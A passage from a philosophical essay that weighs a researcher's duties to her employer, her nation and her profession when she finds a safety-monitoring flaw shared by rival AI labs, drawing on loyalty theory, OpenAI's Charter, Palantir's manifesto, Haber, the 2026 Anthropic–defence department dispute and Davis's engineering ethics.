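None of the four arguments requires the researcher to feel attached to A. Some defenders of the employer think she also owes it loyalty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes as a disposition to stick with an association one values for its own sake, even when that requires sacrifice.

The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that anyone can owe loyalty to a company. According to EBSCO's survey of research on whistleblowing, he held that employers and employees owe each other no loyalty because the employer is interested only in profit. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, reconstructs Duska's argument from two premises: loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and employment does not demand such sacrifice.

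Corvino replies that one premise or the other is false, depending on what Duska means by such relationships. If he means those in which people expect nothing back, friendship doesn't qualify, since friends often expect help in return, yet friends plainly can owe each other loyalty. If he means any relationship in which people sometimes make sacrifices they aren't specifically paid for, many jobs qualify, as when an engineer gives up a weekend to fix a colleague's mistake.

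This reply shows that Duska hasn't ruled out loyalty to companies, but it doesn't show that any given company has earned it. Duska's point about profit still gives some reason to doubt that a given company has. Someone who stays loyal to an employer that would dismiss her to save a little money may be making a mistake, even if her loyalty is coherent.

The two sides disagree less about what employees should do. Corvino agrees with Duska that loyalty doesn't conflict with a duty to blow the whistle, and the philosopher Larmer considers whistleblowing entirely compatible with loyalty. *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013), a CFA Institute digest for people who work in finance, summarises the opposing view that membership of an organisation creates real obligations and that a whistleblower has to sacrifice one binding duty to meet another.

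Larmer's position is attractive when a company has done something wrong, since a loyal employee may want to stop it from doing worse. The shared flaw case is different because A hasn't done anything wrong yet. By warning B, the researcher would give a competitor something useful that belongs to A. On one influential account, loyalty consists in refusing a competitor who tries to draw you away. The encyclopedia replies that people can be loyal to one party without treating others badly, as parents are when they favour their own children without disparaging anyone else's. A loyal researcher could therefore want A to succeed, but not because of an accident at B.

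### Employers that work for humanity

Some frontier laboratories say that they themselves work for humanity. OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 *Charter*, which was still on the company's website in June 2026, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that names a public purpose alongside profit. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) describes documents he found from Anthropic as loosely equivalent to OpenAI's.

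Willison found that OpenAI also cut its formal mission statement in 2024, from several sentences to one that doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026) reports that the change has raised concern about investors' influence. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more conciliatory and more political than the Charter.

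An employee of such a company could be loyal to its managers, its board or its mission. If she is loyal to the managers, the Charter makes no difference to her. If she is loyal directly to the mission, the case for loyalty to the employer becomes a case for loyalty to humanity, and she could disobey everyone at the company while claiming to be the only loyal person there. The encyclopedia's history of loyalty describes a precedent, in which subjects who despaired of a corrupt monarch but didn't want to be called traitors said they were loyal to the institution of kingship and not to that king.

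It is hard to say who should decide whether an employer has failed in its mission. A clerk at a famine charity may be right that the charity spends its money badly, but he still can't give the money away himself, because the donors and the law have entrusted it to the trustees. A laboratory's board has similar authority to interpret the laboratory's mission, as long as it makes an honest attempt to do so.

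OpenAI's board has some power to use that authority. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the non-profit foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* (2026) puts the foundation's stake in the company at 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but understates the foundation's control by inferring from this that it has given up nearly three-quarters of it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, the directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee has a duty to the mission alone. However, Altman sits on the foundation's board, so the managers are not wholly separate from the people who oversee them.

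If laboratory A had the same rules, a manager who told the researcher to keep quiet to protect sales would be giving her a reason that A's own directors couldn't use. She could take the matter to the safety committee and correctly describe this as loyalty to A. The Charter would also help her, because OpenAI says there that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve it. Few ordinary companies have such a reason to warn B.

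### Fiduciary duties to users

The Charter is unusual in naming humanity as the beneficiary of a company's fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers can owe such duties to a much smaller group, the long-term users of their assistants.

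In Lange's account, a developer can owe its users loyalty, competent care, good faith in changing the system, and candour about facts they need to know. These duties arise when the developer has power over users and has also undertaken to act for them; power alone is not enough. A developer can give this undertaking through the design of a product. An assistant built to give advice or companionship presents itself as attentive to users' interests and invites them to rely on it. A general-purpose assistant may do the same once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information.

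These duties are stricter than a duty to avoid harm. A trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she personally profits has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Similarly, Lange thinks a developer breaches its duty of loyalty if it puts its interest in keeping people engaged ahead of users' interests when shaping an assistant, even if no one is harmed. The developer must eliminate the conflict of interest or keep it from influencing decisions about users. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

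Heath would disagree, because he holds that managers owe fiduciary duties only to the firm's owners and that nobody can have a duty to advance the interests of the other party in an adversarial transaction. Lange answers that a long relationship with an assistant differs from an ordinary sale, because the user receives continuing support and can't check how the developer exercises its judgment. Lange seems right about AI companions and advisers. Lawyers and financial advisers also sell their services in a market, and they owe fiduciary duties to their clients. The case for a fiduciary duty is weaker when someone occasionally asks a model to tidy up a spreadsheet.

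The duties Lange describes belong to the developer, but only its staff can carry them out. He wants companies to separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what affects users, to record the reasons for their decisions, and to make identifiable people accountable. If a manager told an employee to increase engagement at users' expense, she could then refuse on the grounds that she was protecting the company from breaching its own duties. She might, however, be helping the company show its users a loyalty it doesn't owe her. Lange notes that employers have great power over their employees' interests without becoming their fiduciaries.

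The duty of care also includes a duty to investigate. A developer that could discover a pattern of harm to its users but doesn't look has already failed them. By extension, A could hardly treat the researcher's discovery as an inconvenience, and it might have to tell its users that they were less protected than they had thought. However, A would owe this only to its own users, since B and C would be responsible for theirs. A's loyalty to its users might even require it to repair its monitoring before warning anyone else, if an early warning could leak and help attackers.

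Legal scholars have objected to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the platforms' business model has built-in conflicts of interest and partly because the fiduciary label might discourage stronger regulation. Lange limits his claim to long-term assistants and offers it as a complement to regulation. This addresses the concern about regulation better than the concern about conflicts of interest, which he concedes are hard to remove with current methods.

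### What the researcher should do on this view

On the employer's view, the researcher should report the flaw to A in full, help repair A's monitoring, and recommend that A warn the other laboratories. She should accept reasonable decisions about who sends the warning, when, and how much it reveals about A's own system. If her managers refuse to send a warning, she should go to the board. She shouldn't contact B or C herself while A is still honestly trying to deal with the problem.

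The view is weakest if the board also refuses and people are in serious danger. The adversary argument doesn't justify A's refusal, and if silence now wrongs the people at risk, her promise no longer requires it. Some defenders would still tell her to resign rather than disclose, because disclosure might damage trust at every laboratory. But they would have to show that the loss of trust was worse than the danger.

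The employer's view gives her no reason to prefer B to C. Both are A's competitors, and A may warn either of them unless the law forbids it.

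## The case for the nation

From the employer's point of view, laboratories B and C are both competitors. A professional who thinks her first duty is to her country will treat them very differently, because B's success helps her country and C's may threaten it.

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make the best-known current case for this view in the United States in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to armies, intelligence agencies and police, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, and the post had 32 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). The first point is that Silicon Valley could not have succeeded without the United States and so owes it "a moral debt", and that its engineering elite therefore has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation"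 (reprinted in Gülen, 2026).

In an Indian Express opinion piece, Sharma and Monalisa observe that such language would matter differently if it came only from a commentator. Palantir profits when engineers regard defence work as a duty, so the argument deserves careful checking. But people with no financial stake in it have long held the same view.

### The debt to the country

The American state paid for much of the software industry's groundwork. The Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet, missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, and public grants supported academic research on machine learning for decades. The state also runs schools and courts, and its armed forces let companies work in peace. According to the debt argument, engineers who have gained so much from their country owe it something in return, and when it needs defending,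 they owe it the skills it helped them acquire.

Plato gives an early version of this argument in the *Crito*. Socrates refuses to escape from prison, partly because he imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that they brought him up and educated him.

People can usually choose how to repay a kindness. An engineer already pays taxes, and she might repay her country further by writing software for hospitals. Palantir answers that "free email is not enough", in a line quoted by *Palantir posts mini-manifesto denouncing inclusivity and ‘regressive’ cultures*. This answer has some merit. If a woman's neighbours took her in after a fire and their own house is now burning, she can't repay them with a thank-you card. But the comparison fits a country under attack much better than one at peace.

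It is also unclear who owes the debt and to whom. The companies that won the early contracts seem to owe more than a 25-year-old engineer who joined the industry last year. The United States also did not pay for all of the industry's foundations. A British scientist invented the web at a European laboratory near Geneva, and Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips with Dutch machines. If paying for the foundations creates a debt, American engineers owe something to several countries, even if they owe the most to their own.

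### Protecting fellow citizens

The protection argument does not depend on past favours. Palantir assumes in its summary that somebody will build AI weapons and that the only open question is who. If rival states will build them anyway, a country that refuses to do so leaves its people open to attack or blackmail. Few people have the skills to prevent this, so those who do should help, just as the man in the bar who knows about the poisoned drink should speak up.

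This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, because almost everyone agrees that people may defend themselves and their neighbours. But it justifies only work that really protects people, and engineers can be badly wrong about which work does.

The maxim that a scientist belongs to humanity in peacetime and to his country in wartime is usually attributed to the German chemist Fritz Haber. Before the First World War, he found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, which gave the world cheap fertiliser and Germany explosives. When war broke out in 1914, he put his Berlin institute at the army's service. He proposed using chlorine as a weapon and supervised its release near Ypres on 22 April 1915, in the first large lethal gas attack of the war.

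Haber hoped gas would end the deadlock in the trenches and save lives by shortening the war. The chlorine opened a gap in the Allied line, but the German army had too few reserves ready to exploit it. Five months later the British released chlorine at Loos. The war went on three more years, and German soldiers had to fight in gas masks too. Haber could not have predicted all of this, but he could have expected British and French chemists to reason as he did.

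### Fair play among citizens

The fair play argument addresses the doubt of an engineer who accepts the protection argument but thinks her own refusal might not matter, since the army could hire somebody else. National defence is a cooperative scheme in which some people pay taxes and others risk their lives. Anyone who enjoys the resulting safety but refuses her share of the burden takes advantage of them, even if the scheme would survive without her. Any single soldier could also say that the army would manage without him. Fortune reports that Palantir has called for bringing back the military draft, which fits this reasoning.

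The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. Nozick thought that a man who has enjoyed the broadcasts all year does not have to give up a day to run the system, because he never asked for it. People don't ask for national defence either, and they can't opt out of it. George Klosko, a political theorist, replied that some goods are so necessary to any life that people owe a contribution simply because they receive them. His main example is physical security, which seems quite different from entertainment.

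Even if Klosko is right, someone still has to say what a fair share is. A dentist pays for defence through taxes, so an AI researcher could ask why she should contribute her career as well. One answer is that states have sometimes asked more of people with rare skills. In 1950, for example, the United States began drafting doctors as a separate group, but under a law that set the terms of their service and applied to all of them. The fair play argument therefore supports obeying such a fair law better than it supports Palantir's claim that engineers should volunteer.

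### "Scientists have motherlands"

China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a similar appeal to scientists on 11 September 2020. "Science has no borders, but scientists have motherlands," he said (Xi, 2020, *Translation*, published by Stanford's DigiChina project). He asked them to uphold "the supremacy of the national interest and the people's interest". His models included the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and the physicist Deng Jiaxian, who worked on the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Three days earlier, the country's top engineering academy had told scientists to carry forward "the torch of patriotism, self-sacrifice and diligence", according to China Daily's *Scientists can learn from Xi's 'solemn' words* (2020).

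Xi's idea of service is broader than Palantir's. He mentions national defence but says more about imported seeds, polluted farmland, dependence on foreign oil, an ageing population and slow progress in biomedicine and medical equipment. He worries that other countries control some of the technologies that Chinese industry needs. But he also wants foreign scientists to work in China, and he argues that the more other countries blockade China, the more it must avoid closing itself off. He ends the speech by speaking of a common destiny for humankind.

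The appeal is not unique to China. Louis Pasteur made nearly the same one when he opened his institute in Paris in 1888, saying that science has no country, but the man of science must have one.

A commentator in DigiChina's *Experts*, a set of specialists' responses to the speech, expected some people to use the line about motherlands to justify suspicion of Chinese students and Chinese-American researchers. The commentator thought the line instead suggested that scientists were not already committed to Xi's cause, since a leader has no need to flatter people who are. Xi seemed to be courting scientists who were irritated by the state's repeated interventions. Karp and Zamiska likewise wrote their book because they thought too few American engineers felt the obligation it describes. Neither the speech nor the book is good evidence of what scientists in either country believe.

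### Researchers from abroad

Many researchers at American AI laboratories grew up in other countries, including China, which complicates the debt argument. Suppose a researcher went to school and university in Beijing at public expense and now works in California. Under that argument, she owes the United States something for the research her work builds on, but she also owes China for her education. The more weight American companies give to such debts, the stronger they make China's claim on their own staff.

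Qian's career suggests that a country can lose its claim to a scientist's skills by treating him as an enemy. He trained at American universities, did rocket research for the American military and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years before letting him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. Qian had received a great deal from the United States, but it would be hard to argue that he still owed its armed forces his skills after that.

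The other two arguments apply better to foreign-born researchers. A researcher from Beijing who lives in California enjoys American security now, and her neighbours are among the people an attack would hurt. But she can't vote, and her visa may depend on her job. Under fair play, people owe a full share of the burdens only if they get a fair share of the benefits, so she may owe less than a citizen. She may also have parents in China, and the protection argument gives her no reason to care less about them.

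### Unjust states and unjust orders

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered public institutions to dismiss their Jewish staff. Haber came from a Jewish family and had converted to Christianity as a young man. He could have kept his post because of his war service, but he would have had to dismiss his Jewish colleagues. He resigned, left Germany and died in Basel the following January.

Hardly anyone would say that Haber still owed his work to the German state. A defender of the debt argument can explain why by distinguishing the country that educated him from the government that had taken it over. Under the fair play argument, members of a scheme don't owe it their cooperation if it persecutes them. The protection argument is the most likely to hold when the state is unjust. A Soviet engineer who designed tanks in 1942 worked for a murderous government, but she was also protecting millions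 of people from an invader who meant to enslave or kill them, and she owed her work to those people rather than to Stalin.

Unjust orders from a tolerably just state are a harder case. A debt to the state, like a promise to an employer, doesn't oblige anyone to wrong a third party. Germany had agreed in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases, but its troops released the chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, not projectiles. Haber would have needed to show that the attack was permissible before his duty to Germany could count in favour of it.

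### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the American defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fought over limits on the military use of Anthropic's Claude models. Both claimed to be serving the country.

The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

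Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026, shortly before the department's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by affirming the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

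Amodei had a different reason for each restriction. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable for them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said the department had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability.

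The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. On 4 March it sent Anthropic two notices applying the label under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was still defending the decision in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers were exactly who was in the department's supply chain. His description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that only two restrictions remained.

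In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law as unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law covers what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the second covers "any person". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is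 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant one.

The department's best argument is that a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that might refuse a task halfway through. The judges in the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department believed its contract covered. That risk is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei accepted as the department's right. The designation goes further, because it also bars the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

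Someone who believes she owes her first duty to the nation can take either side. Anthropic failed in that duty if it means doing whatever the government lawfully asks. But if it means protecting fellow citizens, an engineer may sometimes have to protect them from their own government's surveillance, or tell the army that a weapon isn't ready. Defenders of the department would reply that only elected governments may make such judgments for the country.

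Anthropic's first restriction is quite nationalist. It protects Americans from mass surveillance, while Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence. Someone who thinks professionals owe the same duties to all people would have to explain why foreigners get less protection.

### How staff at rival laboratories responded

Employees of Google and OpenAI soon published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, nearly 900 had signed by 10 March,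 which is still a small share of the two workforces.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

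On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and signed in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing a leading American laboratory would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They also wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as Newswav reports. Others who filed briefs included Microsoft and 22 former senior military officials, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*.

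These employees were helping a competitor of their own employers, and they justified it partly by the national interest. Their 2026 brief was about which military uses were fit for an American company to supply. Google staff had rejected military work altogether in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the military. They wrote in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google chose not to renew its part of the contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

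### Whether the duty binds both sides

If the three arguments are sound, they apply to scientists in China as well as in the United States. A Chinese researcher has probably received at least as much from her state as an American has from his, and her fellow citizens are just as exposed if only the other side arms. Both researchers can be doing their duty while working against each other, as opposing lawyers in a trial can. But an American who relies on these arguments can't blame the Chinese researcher for working on her country's weapons, and he has to expect her to do it. The harm that can follow when both sides reason this way is a separate objection.

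Some defenders would reject the symmetry by claiming that only a free country can demand this kind of service. Amodei leans this way in his statement when he says he wants to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries". This claim avoids the conclusion that the Chinese researcher ought to help arm her state, but it means the duty is owed to a form of government, wherever it exists, rather than to one's own nation. An American who accepted it would have as much reason to defend Denmark's democracy as his own, and he would have to ask whether each order he received was compatible with democracy.

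### What the researcher should do on this view

If the nation comes first, the researcher should make sure that laboratory B learns about the flaw, even if A would prefer to keep the advantage. B's users are mostly her fellow citizens, and her government may use B's models. Protecting her country then outweighs her contract with A. She should first ask A to pass on the warning. If A refuses, she should go to a government body that can tell B privately, because a public warning would also reach C and anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw.

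Laboratory C is a harder case. Repairing C's monitoring might help a rival deploy its models with more confidence, and her country's intelligence services might want to exploit the weakness. If the flaw were in C's missiles, these considerations would usually be reason enough not to warn C, since a missile that misses does her country no harm. But a dangerous model that goes undetected at C could attack computers anywhere, including in her own country. The protection argument may therefore favour warning C, even for someone who gives no weight to the safety of the citizens of C's country. Most people who put their country first do give foreigners some weight, so they would also support a warning that did their own country little harm.

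However, the researcher shouldn't contact C herself, because her government is more likely to know whether C has already found the flaw and how C's government would use the information. She should give her government the finding, explain why a failure at C could hurt people at home, and argue for a warning if she thinks one is justified. If the government tells her to keep quiet, on this view she must, unless the order is so plainly unjust that she no longer owes obedience.

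## The case for the profession

A researcher who puts her employer or country first sees people at other laboratories mainly as competitors, allies or threats. On a third view, people who do the same work are her colleagues no matter who pays them, and she owes her professional duties to them.

The philosopher Michael Davis, who defined the public by its vulnerability to engineers, gave the best-known version of this view in his 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*. The essay explains why an engineer should follow her profession's code when her employer wants her to break it and breaking it might also serve her own interests. Davis bases his answer on his view of the purpose of codes.

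### Codes as conventions

Luegenbiehl and Davis think the wish to look like doctors and lawyers explains too little about engineers' codes. The American Bar Association adopted its code first, in 1908, but engineers modelled their early codes on that of Britain's civil engineers and didn't copy the lawyers' licensing or enforcement. Engineers also argued about what was in their codes, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted to have one.

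Davis thinks a code is a convention among members of an occupation who want to serve an ideal better together than they could alone. The engineers' ideal is roughly to design, build and maintain safe and useful things. Most engineers would rather not cut corners, but one who refuses on her own may lose her job to someone less careful. She can refuse without much risk only if most other engineers would refuse too. Davis calls this a coordination problem, which a code helps to solve by letting each engineer know what to expect of the rest.

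Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine engineering without the convention to show what it achieves. The daily work would hardly change, but occasionally an employer would ask for something profitable that put other people at risk, and an engineer could object only as a private person. The employer could treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and replace her. If only one of ten engineers who could do the job refuses, she loses the work and another does it. If nine refuse and the client knows why, changing the design may be easier than finding the tenth.

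### Fair play without a promise

According to Davis's *Engineering and ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), engineers hold that a colleague commits herself to the profession's code when she claims to be an engineer. She might object that she never agreed to the code, since she can do her job without joining a society that has one, but Davis says other engineers never accept this defence.

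In *Profession and Professionalism*, Davis bases an engineer's duty to meet the profession's standards on fair play. Employers hire people who claim to be engineers because engineers have a reputation for a certain kind of work. Engineers keep that reputation only as long as most of them meet the profession's standards. A person who uses the title to get a job and then does less than the standards require takes advantage of everyone who met them. Davis regards this as cheating, because she chose to join a cooperative practice and then broke its rules. Cheating is normally wrong, so she has a moral obligation to meet the standards unless something outweighs it.

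This version of fair play avoids Nozick's objection that neighbours can't put you under an obligation by broadcasting entertainment you didn't ask for. People choose whether to call themselves engineers, and they get the benefits of the title only if they do.

On Davis's theory, an engineer owes it to other engineers to put the public first. The duty mainly protects the public, but she does not owe it to them. The public is like Y's mother in Hart's example, who benefits when X keeps his promise to Y to look after her. Anyone who thinks an engineer owes the same care directly to the public needs a further argument.

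The duty also depends on what other engineers do. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if engineers didn't generally act as their code requires, it would be "a dead letter", and an engineer would have to rely on her private judgment. Some evidence suggests that engineers do generally act as it requires. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, describes a study by Davis and his colleagues of ten firms in and around Chicago, where engineers were not conscious of codes but did stress safety and quality. People can follow a convention without having read it, as most speakers follow the rules of grammar. Still, engineers might also stress safety because they fear lawsuits or are decent people, so the study doesn't show that the convention explains their behaviour.

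### Robert Lund's two hats

Davis's main example is Robert Lund's change of mind about launching Challenger. Lund's engineers at Morton Thiokol had little evidence about how the boosters' seals, called O-rings, behaved in the cold. The seals had tended to erode on earlier flights, and had eroded most on the coldest launch. The company had done almost no tests below 40°F (about 4°C), and the temperature at the launch site would be close to freezing. Lund had chaired the meeting at which the engineers unanimously advised against launching.

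The Space Center's staff were appalled at how thin the evidence was, and they wanted to launch. According to Cleveland State University's textbook, the programme was behind schedule and Congress was grumbling. A launch on time would let the president announce the first teacher in space in his State of the Union message the following evening. But the Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and Thiokol would not give it without Lund's. Lund at first repeated his objections, but he changed his mind after his boss, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

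Davis takes Mason to have meant that Lund should weigh safety against other things, such as the company's interests. Mason was an engineer too, so he probably didn't mean that Lund should forget what he knew about seals. Ordinary morality often permits this kind of weighing. A parent who drives a child to school slightly increases the risk that someone will die on the road, and nobody thinks the parent has done wrong. The engineers' convention is stricter because it puts public safety ahead of the employer's wishes.

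Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine how Mason might have argued if Lund had refused. He could have said that a sensible engineer gives safety great weight but considers other things too, that both men's jobs were at risk, and that the Space Center would start looking for a more agreeable supplier. But almost any engineer under pressure could use this argument. Lund couldn't allow other engineers to excuse themselves by citing their employer's welfare or their own, because the code exists to deal with that temptation. He therefore had no principle that would justify an exception for him alone. By giving way, he let down the engineers whose past conduct had made it possible for someone in his position to refuse.

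Davis can say that Lund let down other engineers and also wronged the seven astronauts who died, by exposing them to a grave danger they didn't know about. Anyone in Lund's position would have had a duty not to do that to the astronauts. His fellow engineers had an additional complaint, which only members of the profession could make.

### A bargain with society

The usual rival to Davis's theory treats professional ethics as a bargain between a profession and society. Cleveland State University's textbook gives a version of it. Most people can't tell whether a bridge is safe, so they have to trust the engineers who design and inspect it. Society lets professionals set their own standards of admission and discipline one another, and in return expects them to use their expertise for the public good.

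Luegenbiehl and Davis object that society doesn't much care which code engineers adopt. They add that the early codes were full of rules about how engineers should treat one another, some of which society had reason to dislike, such as the ban on supplanting a colleague. These objections are stronger against the bargain as an account of how the codes arose than as an account of what engineers owe. Even if engineers wrote their codes for their own purposes, they might owe society something for the privileges it later gave them.

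The bargain is harder to apply when members of a profession work for rival states, because it isn't clear which society made it. Particular governments grant the privileges, which vary by country. According to *Status and Stakes of Engineering Ethics?* in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology, engineers must register in Spain, Portugal, Italy and at least some parts of Canada. In France and Germany, the question whether engineers are "true professionals" doesn't arise, because the law recognises no such status. If the researcher at laboratory A has a bargain with the American public, it gives her no duty to C's users, and her counterpart at C has a separate bargain with a different public. The account would then support much the same conduct as the case for the nation. A bargain with humanity wouldn't solve this, because no institution can grant or withdraw privileges on humanity's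 behalf. In any case, AI researchers have no such privileges yet, since their high pay comes from the market and anyone may do the work.

Davis's convention crosses borders more easily, because engineers in two countries can follow the same standards without asking either government. Whether they do is partly a factual question. In *Engineering as a Global Profession*, Davis (2021) asks whether engineering is one global profession, like medicine, or many national or regional ones, like law. National codes differ on how far engineers must obey their country's laws. According to ASCE's *Reviewing the Civil Engineers Ethical Obligations at Home and Abroad Part 2* (2019), Japan's civil engineers must work "in full understanding of all laws, rules, and regulations". The German code asks engineers to honour their country's laws only "insofar as they do not contradict universal ethical principles",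 which gives German engineers a standard they could share with foreign engineers.

### Merton's scientists

In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a much wider group, scientists, and argued that they follow four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal tests, whatever the nationality, race or religion of the person who makes it. Communism, which later writers often call communalism to avoid confusion, means treating findings as common property, so that a discoverer keeps little except the credit. Disinterestedness means that answering to other experts restrains scientists' self-interest. Organised scepticism means scrutinising every claim, including those of colleagues.

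Merton wrote during the war, after physicists loyal to the Nazis had attacked what they called Jewish physics. He remarked that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia. On Merton's account, Haber's contribution belonged to science, regardless of what Germany thought of his ancestry or what he thought he owed it.

Scientists as a whole don't form a profession in Davis's sense, because botanists and physicists have different occupations. But the argument from fair play requires only a cooperative practice. A safety researcher who reads other people's papers and uses their tests takes part in one, and so do researchers at C if they publish too. Merton considered secrecy the opposite of common ownership, so on his account she would need a good reason to withhold the flaw from the field.

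Many scientists fall short of these norms. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed 42 scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, reported in 1974 that they also saw a use for secrecy and for stubborn commitment to a theory. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries surveyed more than 3,000 American scientists and reported in 2007 that most endorsed norms like Merton's but thought other scientists often behaved differently. Even if that belief is too pessimistic, it can weaken the norms in practice, because people are less willing to share when they expect others to take without giving.

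### Self-interest, isolation and shared mistakes

Davis's description of a code as protection from competition could almost describe a cartel. Civil engineers who agreed not to underbid one another each gave up a way of winning work on condition that the others did the same, and outsiders paid more as a result. Engineers who refuse to cut corners on safety make the same kind of agreement, but it makes outsiders safer.

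Professions sometimes cross this line. Sadowski, in a critique of codes of ethics, observes that some professions give most weight to legal liability, loyalty to clients and their own reputation. Byrne cites a 1982 case in which the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for damage to a small company called Hydrolevel. An engineer with ties to an established manufacturer had helped shape the society's interpretation of its boiler safety code, and the manufacturer used that interpretation to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

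Davis can reply that members have no duty to follow a rule that merely enriches them, because it doesn't serve the profession's ideal. That is correct, but the members themselves still judge whether a rule serves that ideal. An association of AI safety researchers could, for example, call for tests that only the largest laboratories can afford, or agree to keep embarrassing findings within the field. Outsiders would have to watch for such abuses.

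Byrne mainly objects that Davis cuts engineers off from society. Davis holds that engineers should not be blamed for ignoring the social effects of labour-saving machines, "about which they can only guess", because society should deal with those effects through politics. Byrne thinks this wrongly assumes that a professional has no ethical duties at work beyond those her profession imposes.

This is partly unfair to Davis. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that professionals have responsibilities beyond their profession and can't escape blame by showing that it told them what to do. But the theory still encourages engineers to look mainly to one another. According to Byrne, Davis equated the general public with the society's own membership when he discussed the boiler case. A safety researcher who thought this way might consult only her fellow researchers about a danger that mostly threatens other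 people.

A group can also share a bad standard. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, argues that a group's standards count as ethics only if they are morally permissible. On this view, there can be no profession of torturers and no genuine "Nazi ethics", and a clause in a professional code requiring members to obey their country's laws is void if those laws are unjust.

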